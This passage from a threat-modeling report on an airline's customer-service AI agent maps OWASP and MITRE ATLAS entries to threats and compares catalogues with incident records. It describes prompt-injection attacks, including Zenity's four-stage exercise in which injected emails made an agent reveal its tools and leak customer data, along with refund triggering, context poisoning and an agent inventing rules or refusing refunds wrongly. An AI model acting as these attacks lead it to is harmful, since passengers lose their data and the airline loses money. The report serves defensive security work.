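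The damage happens at the refund tool (C6), but an attacker can't get in through it because it accepts only a booking number and an amount. The log (C7) is not a problem now because no model reads it, but it would become one if the airline started using a model to summarise it.

The table gives the result for all 20 entries in OWASP's 2025 list for language models and its list for agents. T1 to T8 are the threats that remain after merging.

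| OWASP entry | What it would mean for the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection; agent goal hijack | Text in an email, document or booking redirects the agent | T1, T2, T3 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The agent sends booking details or staff notes to the wrong person | T1, T6 |
| Excessive agency; tool misuse | The agent can look up any booking, although a request usually concerns one | T1, T2 |
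| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses its own broad access on behalf of whoever writes | T1 |
| System prompt leakage | An attacker learns which tools the agent has and where the $300 limit lies | T1, T2 |
| Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it | T1, T2 |
| Data and model poisoning; memory and context poisoning | A customer's text enters the complaint notes and affects later replies | T3 |
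| Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a refund because the agent's explanation sounds convincing | T4 |
| Misinformation | The agent promises too much or wrongly refuses a refund | T5 |
| Cascading failures | One outdated document leads to the same wrong answer for days | T5 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | A customer's question brings up documents meant for employees | T6 |
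| Supply chain vulnerabilities (one entry in each list) | The model's host changes the model, or an attacker alters a software component | T7 |
| Unbounded consumption | Long or repeated emails run up the bill | T8 |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent has no tool that runs code | Discard |
| Insecure communication between agents | The airline runs only one agent | Discard |
| Rogue agents | The team found no path that the other rows do not cover | Discard |

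The reasons for discarding an entry are worth recording. If the airline later gives the agent a tool that runs scripts, the team can see at once that it needs to restore "unexpected code execution" to the threat model.

Merging was necessary because the lists overlap so much. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an online guide that maps the catalogues to each other, groups OWASP's prompt injection, system prompt leakage and agent goal hijack with two ATLAS techniques under one heading. But a team can merge too much. Although T1 and T2 could both start with the same hidden text, they cause different harms and need different countermeasures.

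ATLAS adds a closer match than anything in the incident-based table. In June 2025, Zenity's researchers attacked a customer-service agent that they had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on one at the consulting firm McKinsey. Like the airline's agent, it read a mailbox open to customers, looked up their history and sent emails. The copy of the ATLAS case study in PromptRiskDB describes four stages:

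1. The researchers found a mailbox that an AI agent was managing.
2. They sent prompt injections to discover its tools and sources of information.
3. With this knowledge, they wrote a prompt that made the agent retrieve private customer data.
4. The agent sent the data out with its own email tool.

Microsoft fixed the problem, and the researchers' prompts no longer work, although others might. This was an exercise, so no customer lost data, but it confirmed that an agent's ordinary ability to send email is enough to leak data, without EchoLeak's image link. The second stage also matters for the airline, because the airline could notice emails that ask the agent about its tools before any data leaves.

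ATLAS contains other techniques the team might not have thought of, such as harvesting credentials through a document search. If the staff procedures in C4 include a password for an internal system, a customer could ask the agent for it.

### The ranked table

| Rank | Threat | Closest ATLAS technique and its maturity | Path | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | An email makes the agent collect passengers' data and send it out | Exfiltration via an agent's tool: realized | C1 → C3 → C5 → C1 | Release a booking only to the address on it; limit lookups per email |
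| T2 | Instructions in an email or a booking field trigger refunds | Prompt injection: realized | C1 or C5 → C2 → C3 → C6 | Let ordinary software decide whether a refund is due, and how much |
| T3 | A customer's text in the complaint notes changes replies to other people | Context poisoning: demonstrated | C4 → C2 → C3 → C1 | Keep customers' words out of the search index |
| T4 | An employee approves a large refund after reading a misleading explanation | None | C3 → C6 | Show the employee the booking and the fare rule, not only the agent's account |
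| T5 | The agent states a false rule, including a wrong refusal | None | C4 or C3 → C1 | Quote the current rule; check a sample of promises and refusals |
| T6 | A customer gets staff procedures or a password from the document search | Data from AI services: demonstrated | C4 → C3 → C1 | Give the agent a separate index of public documents |
| T7 | A changed model or an altered component makes the agent behave differently | Compromise of AI software in the supply chain: realized | C2 or C3 | Repeat a fixed set of tests after every change |
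| T8 | Someone runs up the bill with long or repeated emails | Cost harvesting: feasible for two sub-techniques | C1 → C2 → C3 | Limit the length and number of emails per sender |

This order does not follow the maturity labels. T7 is "realized" but ranks below T3 and T6, which are "demonstrated", because an attacker would first have to compromise a supplier to carry out T7, while T3 and T6 require only an email. T4 and T5 have no label, so an airline that sorted its threats by maturity would put them last, however often they occurred.

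The countermeasures also needed adapting. One of MITRE's recommendations for OpenClaw is to restrict an agent's use of tools when it is working with untrusted data. Every refund at the airline begins with an email from a stranger, so applying this rule strictly would prevent the agent from issuing any refunds.

Another recommendation is to have a person approve the agent's actions. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 daily emails lead to a refund, and each approval takes three minutes. Approvals would then take ten hours of work a day, which would cancel much of the benefit of having an agent, and tired employees would be more likely to fall for T4.

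A narrower rule looks more practical. The model could read the email and fill in a form with the booking number and the reason for the request. Ordinary software would then calculate the refund from the booking and the fare rules. A hidden instruction could still make the model enter the wrong booking number, but it could not create a refund that the rules forbid. This would also address a weakness MITRE identified in OpenClaw, that a single agent both reads untrusted text and takes powerful actions.

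### Do lists of threats help people find them?

Critics of catalogues often object that people stop looking once they have checked every item. Defenders usually reply that people without security training would find very little without one. Experiments from before the current generation of AI agents give some support to each side.

In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students in computer science applied STRIDE. They found 1.8 valid threats per hour on average. About 81% of the threats they reported were correct, but they found only about 36% of the valid ones.

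A threat table can therefore be mostly right and still omit most of what matters. A second team that starts from scratch might find omissions that a review of the finished table would mostly miss. If two teams each found 36% of the threats independently, they would find 59% between them (1 − 0.64²). In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since some threats are hard for everyone to spot.

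The study does not establish whether STRIDE itself helped, because every group used it. Experienced professionals might do better than students.

*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports a study with air traffic management professionals. Participants without security expertise used either a general catalogue or one written for air traffic management, while security experts did the same assessment without a catalogue. The two groups identified threats and countermeasures of about the same quality.

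That result is encouraging for an airline whose customer-service staff will do part of the threat modeling. But the groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality. It also compared non-experts with a catalogue to experts without one, and had no group of non-experts without a catalogue. This makes it hard to tell how much of the non-experts' success came from the catalogue and how much from their knowledge of air traffic.

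Non-expert participants complained that a catalogue was hard to navigate, especially a large and general one. Experts mainly valued the shared terms and the chance to check that they had forgotten nothing. A team of beginners may therefore do better with OWASP's 20 entries than with 101 techniques. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) also argues for shared terms. In the consultancy's experience, teams without a common vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise", so a catalogue can reduce box-ticking.

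The best evidence for the objection comes from outside security. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people got a version that left out several major causes. They should have assigned about 47% of the failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

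The same research found that people judged a cause to be more important when the diagram split it into two branches. ATLAS lists several sub-techniques for some techniques and none for others, so a team using it might give a threat more weight simply because MITRE has described it in more detail.

Neither security study involved AI systems, and the participants had no language models to help them. A language model could go through all 707 pairs in the airline's case without getting tired, which might solve the non-experts' problem with large catalogues. It would probably also produce many plausible threats that someone would have to check, and it would still work from the same list, with the same omissions.

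A catalogue is less likely to narrow people's attention if the airline has them write down their own worries before they open it. The employees who used to answer the refund emails are a good choice for this, since they know which fare rules confuse customers and which excuses people try.

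## How far incidents and catalogues agree

The airline now has one threat table built from incidents (I1 to I6) and another built from catalogues (T1 to T8). Coverage, the share of items in one set that have a match in the other, is a way to measure how far two such sources agree. A team has to calculate it in both directions:

- Incident coverage is the share of incidents that fit at least one catalogue entry. If it is low, things are going wrong for which the catalogue has no heading.
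- Entry coverage is the share of catalogue entries with at least one recorded incident. If it is low, the catalogue contains many threats that nobody has recorded in practice.

The airline's tables list threats, not single incidents, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Threat from incidents | Closest threat from catalogues | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| I1: a stranger gets passengers' booking details | T1 | Yes |
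| I2: hidden text triggers a refund | T2 | Yes |
| I3: employees can't stop the agent quickly | None | No |
| I4: customers talk the agent into refunds | T2 | Only if ordinary persuasion counts as prompt injection |
| I5: the agent states a rule that doesn't exist | T5 | Yes |
| I6: AI-written claims flood the mailbox | T8 | Only if false claims count as running up the bill |

Three of the six incident-based threats (50%) have a match on a strict reading, and five (83%) on a generous one. Of the eight taxonomy-based threats, three (38%) have a match on the strict reading and four (50%) on the generous one. The other four, T3, T4, T6 and T7, match no incident in the first table on either reading. The two readings differ only in how willing the team is to call two threats the same. Published coverage figures depend on the same kind of judgment, which coders or language models make hundreds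 of times.

Entry coverage of 100% isn't a sensible goal either. A catalogue that reached it would contain only threats that had already happened to someone.

### Broad categories and high coverage

The breadth of a catalogue's categories has a large effect on its coverage figures. In the extreme case, a catalogue with the single entry "an AI system causes harm" would have perfect coverage in both directions but would be useless to the airline.

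Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, measured this effect using an unusual catalogue, the warnings that companies give investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They then used language models to label the incidents and warnings with the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

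For 1,901 of the incidents, there were filings from both before and after the event. An incident had a match if the company had disclosed the same type of risk in either period. The researchers repeated the comparison with broader categories:

| Categories used for matching | Incidents with a match |
|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% |
| 7 broad domains | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 74% |

Every row covers the same companies, incidents and filings, so broader categories alone raised coverage by 24 percentage points. Even with 24 types, matches can be quite loose. Two coders checked 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both before and after the event. They accepted 89 of the matches, but almost half of those relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

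The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* has nine domains divided into 53 sub-threats, and all 133 incidents in its test fitted one of the domains. The AIID reported these incidents between May 30 and November 17, 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chain problems for 7.

That leaves nine incidents for the other six domains, which cover poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, drift and theft of intellectual property. Those six domains contain 36 of the 53 sub-threats. If each incident belongs to one sub-threat, at least 27 of the 36 had no incident. Even if every sub-threat in the three domains with the most incidents had one, entry coverage would be at most 26 out of 53, or 49%, whereas the catalogue covered 100% of the incidents.

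The 100% is also not very informative, because the misuse domain includes both prompt injection and deepfakes. The airline would counter prompt injection by restricting its refund tool, but a deepfake of its chief executive's voice would require a rule that employees call back before they pay anyone. Knowing that an incident is "misuse" would not help the team choose between these measures.

The test was not independent, because the paper used the AIID and OWASP's frequency assessments to prioritise the taxonomy's sub-threats, then tested the result on AIID incidents. The paper also describes the test inconsistently. Its methods section covers incidents from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, while its results section covers about six months of 2025 and lists misuse as the most common. The test would be more convincing if outsiders used the unchanged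 taxonomy to classify the next year's incidents and could answer "none of these".

### ATLAS, the OWASP list and the research literature

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's list for language-model applications. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers look for categories chosen in advance in each text. They found that the two sources aligned substantially but unevenly, with three kinds of gap.

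Some OWASP categories were underrepresented in the ATLAS case studies. Misinformation could easily be one of them, because it can occur without an attacker.

Another gap concerned weaknesses specific to one kind of data, such as images or sound. For instance, the attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system would be hard to place on a list written for language models.

OWASP's list also had no natural heading for attackers' preparations. The search for a suitable mailbox in Zenity's exercise, for instance, doesn't fit the list because it didn't exploit any weakness in the application. ATLAS has a tactic for such reconnaissance, so the airline could use ATLAS to decide which early signs of an attack to watch for, and OWASP to find the weaknesses it should fix.

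MITRE chose the 52 cases to illustrate attacks, and some are exercises. The comparison therefore can't show how well OWASP's list covers everyday failures or how common each category is in practice.

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) searched more widely for attacks on machine learning that ATLAS might lack. Of the 93 threats they assembled, 26 came from real-world incidents in ATLAS and 12 from the AIID. The other 55, more than half, came from peer-reviewed research.

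They name several threats that ATLAS did not cover. In one, an attacker steals a commercial language model by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers. In another, a model leaks data it memorised during training. In a third, an attacker repeatedly asks the model which of two inputs better fits some description, using each answer to improve the attack until a forbidden request gets through.

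Whether a threat is missing from a catalogue depends on how narrowly one defines the threat. ATLAS already had a general technique for copying a model by querying it, so theft of a commercial language model could count as a new threat or as a new example of an old one. Foundjem and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the attack methods from more than 300 articles, and such a model could easily list the same attack twice if two articles named it differently.

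The AIID had more than 1,000 incidents by the end of 2024 but supplied only 12 of the threats. Most of its incidents are not attacks on machine learning systems, so a team that wants to know how someone might attack a model will find much more in research papers.

### Categories with few or no incidents

The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the group behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses language models to sort recorded incidents into the repository's categories. According to MIT's *Incident overview*, only 2% of the incidents arose before deployment. Incidents are therefore a poor source for identifying threats that arise while a company collects data and trains a model, such as an attacker tampering with the training data.

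The tracker labels about half of the incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos. The airline's agent produces no videos, so the largest group of incidents has little to do with its own behaviour, although criminals could use a deepfake against the airline's employees.

Allmendinger and colleagues found 22 of the MIT repository's 24 risk types among their 1,901 incidents, an entry coverage of 92%. The two missing types may occur among the 7,100 incidents that they couldn't compare with filings from both periods. However, each risk type is broad, and a single incident is enough to count it as covered. Entry coverage was below half for the 53 sub-threats, partly because they are much narrower and there were fewer incidents.

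A category with no incidents can mean that the threat is unrealistic, that it is new, or that nobody outside the company would notice it. The taxonomy's author thinks the low counts for bias and drift probably reflect failures that companies keep to themselves. This is plausible for drift. If a bank's fraud detector slowly gets worse as customers change their habits, the bank may notice rising losses, but a journalist has nothing to report.

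When a threat matches no recorded incident, it makes more sense for the airline to check whether the path to the harm exists than to drop the threat. No incident in its table matches T3, in which a customer's text gets into the complaint notes and affects replies to other people, but the airline can find out in an afternoon whether employees paste customers' emails into those notes.

### Lists made by vendors, companies and testers

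Lists of what can go wrong also exist outside the catalogues. AI vendors publish the kinds of flaw they want researchers to report, companies tell their investors about risks, and developers test models against safety benchmarks. Studies that compare these lists with incidents suggest that they all cover technical faults better than harms that arise from how people and organisations use a system.

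*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. When policies dealt with specific flaws, they usually accepted reports of model extraction (90%) and prompt injection (71%), but were much less likely to accept reports of harmful output (45%), jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations (17%).

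The researchers then linked 320 AIID incidents up to December 2024 to 47 of the vendors. Most concerned the safety of a model's content, which the policies often excluded. Vendors tended to clarify their rules on AI flaws only after academics had studied the problem and incidents had occurred.

A vendor may reasonably exclude hallucinations from a bug bounty, because researchers could submit thousands of wrong answers that the vendor couldn't fix one by one. But the exclusion can also keep problems out of the public record. If a researcher reported that a vendor's model often invents refund rules, the vendor might reject the report, and the problem would probably never get a CVE number.

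The study covers only companies that build AI products, not those that install a chatbot on their website. Its results therefore apply more to the supplier of the airline's model than to the airline, which would need its own way for customers to report wrong answers.

Company filings have a different bias, toward system failures such as errors and attacks. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of these failures, but for only 2% of harms to wider social systems. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk before or after.

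Companies must by law disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so this result is not very surprising. A missing warning also doesn't mean that a company's engineers overlooked the threat, because filings are not threat models. The airline should avoid using its list of financial risks as a threat model, because a passenger who believes a wrong refusal loses money while the airline saves some.

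Safety benchmarks usually test a model's answers. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, argue that such tests can't anticipate the most commonly documented ways AI harms children. They coded 1,331 incidents that involved minors, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. The harms occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable context of use, and less often alongside defects in the model.

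Their examples make the argument concrete:

- Students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to create fake nude images of female classmates. The girls never used the app, so no safeguard that depends on the user's age or behaviour could have protected them.
- A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. A test that checks one answer at a time could miss the danger, because no single message has to be alarming.
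- A weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's mistake was an ordinary one, but the school had no step in which a person confirmed the alarm before the police responded.

The coding method may understate how often models are at fault. If an incident had several causes, the coders recorded only the one closest to the harm, which will often be something a person or an organisation did. The coders also agreed only moderately on the causes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The counts show where failures arose but don't measure how any of the systems would have scored on a benchmark.

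Sparse reports also limited coverage. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents, the reports gave too little detail for the coders to assign a category for the harm to the individual child. An incident can therefore go unmatched even when the catalogue has a suitable heading for it.

### OWASP's vote against 6,639 incidents

The fullest direct comparison of expert judgment with incidents comes from OWASP (2026), which released a new edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications in August. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes how the project added incidents this time:

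1. The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms.
2. Automatic classifiers read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort.
3. Hundreds of practitioners gave their views on which risks matter most, as in earlier years.
4. The final ranking gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

The project's leaders gave the incidents little weight so that one unusual year of data could not override the practitioners. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said the project had enough data to influence the list for the first time in three years.

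The table shows the five risks with the clearest comparison between the vote and the incidents. It draws on a detailed account by Invicti, another security company, titled *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and on Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
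| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Incidents raised it above its place in the vote |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

A weighted average of ranks probably couldn't have produced this order. If prompt injection was 1st in the vote and 11th by incidents, its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would average 2 if it was 2nd in both, which would put it first. The ranking must therefore depend on something more, such as how far ahead each risk was in the vote.

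The top entry in such a list can depend on the choice of weights, which no data can determine. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, prompt injection scores 100 in the vote and 10 by incidents, while disclosure scores 75 in both. If the vote counts for 75% and incidents for 25%, prompt injection ranks first with 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5, against 75 for disclosure. If incidents counted for 28%, disclosure would rank first.

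The classifiers sorted 6,639 records but left 1,075, or 14%, unsorted. If the unsorted records included an unusually large share of prompt injections, perhaps because victims couldn't tell how an attack had worked, the ranking by incidents might look quite different.

Misinformation had the widest gap between the vote and the incidents. OWASP suggests that practitioners underrate it because they still imagine a person reading a wrong answer, when a wrong answer can now trigger an action in another system. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. The airline's agent could make a similar mistake by misreading a fare rule and then issuing a refund.

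Security practitioners may also have ranked misinformation low because they see it as a quality problem that belongs to another team. In that case, the vote would reflect who they think is responsible for a risk as much as how serious they think it is.

The vote and the incident records agree closely on excessive agency, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the two are not independent. Practitioners read about agents deleting databases, and the same incidents later appear in the records. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the record agree most clearly. Zenity sells security for agents, so it benefits from that conclusion, though the risk's rise from sixth to third place fits the spread of agents over the past year.

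### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to what it calls the defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count reflects how much companies spend on defence and is a poor measure of the danger.

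The logic is sound, as an invented example shows. Two kinds of attack each cause ten incidents a year, for opposite reasons.

| | Many attacks, strong defences | Few attacks, weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% | 10% |
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents if 10% succeeded | 1,000 | 10 |

A company that saw only the ten incidents could not tell which column described its situation. If it was the left one, removing its defences might lead to a hundred times as many incidents.

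But defences against prompt injection may not be that good. ReversingLabs reports Wilson's view that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are improving at detecting them. Defences could still be effective if they lie outside the model, for example in strict limits on what an agent may do. Yet OWASP's main advice in the 2026 edition is to build such limits, which suggests that many teams still lack them.

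Companies also spend heavily on keeping sensitive data private, yet disclosure still ranks high when risks are ranked by incidents. If strong defences can push prompt injection out of the top ten, OWASP needs to explain why they haven't done the same for disclosure. The reason may be that disclosure often happens by accident, when employees type confidential data into a model, and filters against attackers don't stop that.

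Explaining the low count as an effect of defences also risks making the vote impossible to contradict. A high count would have confirmed that prompt injection is dangerous, and OWASP reads the low count as a sign that people are fighting it. The explanation is useful only if some result could show that it is wrong.

Prompt injection describes how an attack starts, while several other entries on the OWASP list describe what happens next. In EchoLeak, a prompt injection led to the disclosure of sensitive information. The Morse code message to the trading bot could count as prompt injection or as excessive agency. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record a single label, they may have filed many injections under other entries.

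The effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers put 150 records under prompt injection, 1,200 under disclosure and 900 under excessive agency. If a third of the disclosure and agency records began with an injection, the real number of injections would be 850 (150 + 700), nearly six times the recorded figure.

Vulnerability databases suit conventional software faults much better than attacks on an organisation's AI agent. If someone tricks the airline's own agent with a hidden instruction, the case will probably not get a CVE number, because no vendor needs to update a product. Foundjem and colleagues found that the most frequent vulnerabilities in machine learning code were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows (in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory). That may be part of the reason why incidents raised unbounded consumption,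 which includes denial of service.

The same bias can't explain the high count for misinformation, since vendors rarely accept hallucinations as vulnerabilities. Most of the misinformation records presumably came from the database of AI harms. The ranking by incidents may therefore depend on how many records OWASP took from each kind of database. Taking more from the harm database would probably have made misinformation look even more common, and might have made prompt injection look even rarer.

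A public collection of similar size shows how much the choice of sources matters. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, by the developer emmanuelgjr, maps 7,725 entries to the OWASP lists and ATLAS. The entries include real attacks, CVE records, research demonstrations and red-team findings. According to its documentation, the collection has an entry for each probe in garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, but leaves out most harms that involve only bias. Prompt injection could therefore rank high in such a collection even if it had harmed no one. However, the collection records the attack method separately from the impact, so injections are not hidden under their outcomes.

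Prompt injection may cause fewer losses than practitioners fear, since attackers often have cheaper methods such as phishing. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS labels the technique "realized", which means that real attackers have used it, but not that it does more harm than the other nine risks.

Of these explanations, the most likely to account for much of the gap seems to be that injections are filed under their outcomes. This requires no assumptions about how attackers behave or how good defences are, and OWASP's categories overlap in a way that would lead to such filing. The other explanations could also all be partly true.

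Each of them predicts something different, so data could separate them:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence effect | Many attempts, with far more successes where defences are weak | Logs of attempts and outcomes from systems with different defences |
| Filing under outcomes | Many disclosure and agency records began with an injection | A recount with separate labels for method and outcome |
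| Choice of databases | Prompt injection ranks very differently in each database | Counts for each source |
| Less harm than feared | Few attempts, or small losses even on weakly defended systems | Logs of attempts, records of losses and decoy agents that attract attackers |

The recount would take the least work. Two people could read a random sample of 400 of the 6,639 records and note whether each one began with a prompt injection. If 60 did, the estimate would be 15% of all records, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. That would be roughly 1,000 incidents, easily enough to put prompt injection back in the top ten.

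Attempts are harder to count because they appear mainly in companies' private logs. The airline could at least measure the defence effect on its own system. It could send a copy of each day's emails to a second agent with no filter and a simulated refund tool, then compare the forbidden refunds that the two agents try to make. If the second agent tried to pay $5,000 a month in forbidden refunds and the real agent paid none, the filter would be saving the airline roughly $5,000 a month. This estimate would probably be too low, because attackers who expect a filter may not bother to write.

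## Estimating the failures not yet seen

The airline's two threat tables can't include a failure that no database has recorded and no catalogue's compilers have imagined. Statistical methods used by ecologists and software testers can't describe such a failure either, but they can estimate how many kinds of thing are missing from a record and how likely the next observation is to be a new kind. These methods depend on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

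### New types of failure

Suppose the airline's team collects 200 incidents involving customer-service agents and sorts them into 40 types of failure. Of the 40 types, 18 appear once, 9 appear twice, and the other 13 account for the remaining 164 incidents.

Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next incident is of a new type. This is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. With 18 such types among 200 incidents, the estimate is 9%. The method works because any of the 200 incidents could have arrived last, and in 18 of those 200 cases it would have been the first of its type. With so few incidents, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

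Anne Chao's estimator, from 1984, gives a minimum for the total number of types, including the missing ones. It adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice:

40 + 18² / (2 × 9) = 58

Here, twice as many types appear once as appear twice, which is the expected pattern if each rare type occurs once per 200 incidents on average. In that case, about 18 types will be absent, the same as the number that appear once. If some rare types are much rarer than others, more will be absent, so 58 types is a minimum.

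Both estimates depend on what the team counts as a type. The chance of a new type would be 100% if the team treated every incident as unique, and zero if it used only "attack" and "not an attack". In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it, a definition that suits threat modeling well. An airline that already checks every refund against the fare rules would then not count hidden text in an unfamiliar file format as a new type.

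The estimates also assume that incidents are independent and that the mix of failure types doesn't change. But one well-publicised attack can inspire dozens of imitations, and new abilities bring new failures. In early 2024, for example, attacks on deployed AI systems were largely confined to research, but by 2026 they no longer were. Even if the assumptions held, the 9% would apply only to the next recorded incident, and types of failure that rarely become public would hardly affect it.

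### Comparing two databases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some of them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, can also estimate how many incidents two databases have missed. Suppose one has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 120 appear in both. The first database contains 60% of the incidents in the second, so it may contain about 60% of all incidents. The total would then be 300/0.6 = 500. Together the databases contain 380 different incidents, so about 120 would be in neither.

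The calculation works only if an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. The AIID and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out, so they tend to miss the same incidents. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and the news covered half of them. If the databases picked up 60% and 40% of the covered incidents, they would again have 300 and 200 entries with 120 in common. The estimate would still be 500, because the method can't count incidents that had no chance of entering either database.

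Other problems make the estimate too high. If the team failed to recognise 20 of the 120 shared incidents, perhaps because the two databases gave them different dates, the estimate would rise to 300 × 200/100 = 600. The estimate would also be too high if the databases concentrated on different countries, because they would share few incidents.

The search described earlier found 30 incidents with "agent" in the title. Of these, 16 were in the AIID, 20 in AIAAIC and six in both, which gives a rough estimated total of 16 × 20/6, or about 53. This figure deserves little weight because the counts are small and both databases rely on the news. Insurance claims would be a better second source because they don't depend on journalists, although matching confidential claims to public reports would be difficult.

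### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a company tests a chatbot for a specific failure and sees none in a million sessions. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when p is about three in a million. The company can then be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n sessions with no failures.

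That limit may still be too high for a large service. At 500 million sessions a month, three failures per million would mean 1,500 failures a month.

The airline's agent handles about 60,000 emails a month. After three months without a certain failure, the upper limit on the failure's rate would be 3/180,000, or one in 60,000 emails, which is one failure a month. A larger airline would get the same monthly limit from three clean months, because more emails also mean more opportunities to fail. If the model's host replaced the model every three months, the airline would have to restart its count each time, and could never show from a clean record alone that a failure happens less than once a month.

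The rule also requires that someone would have noticed the failure and that future sessions will resemble past ones. The second condition is false if an attacker searches for an email that causes the failure.

The rule of three is also a useful check when a sample contains no new types of failure. In the same search for agent incidents, none of the 23 missed cases sampled needed a new category. Under the rule, up to 13% of all missed cases could still need one, or as many as 30 of the estimated 230.

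### Testing software and AI agents

Software testers have tried these methods on a much larger scale. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each input as an animal and each path through the program's code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a library for handling images for a week:

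| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | About 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,090 | About 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 |

After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was about one in 142,000. After 24 hours it was one in 1.3 million. The tester could use these estimates to decide when to stop. AFL found no crashes during the week, and the Good–Turing estimate is a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

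Chao's estimate of the total was less steady. After 12 hours it was about 1,000 paths higher than the number the fuzzer found in a week, although it is supposed to be a lower bound. After 24 hours it was too low. This may be partly because AFL doesn't choose inputs independently, but concentrates on variations of inputs that have already reached new paths.

Böhme also forecast how much of the library's code the fuzzer would reach, and eight of 11 forecasts were within one percentage point. The largest error came early, ten minutes into the test, when Böhme predicted that coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. An AI agent that gets a new tool could likewise start failing in many new ways, which nobody could forecast from the record of its earlier failures.

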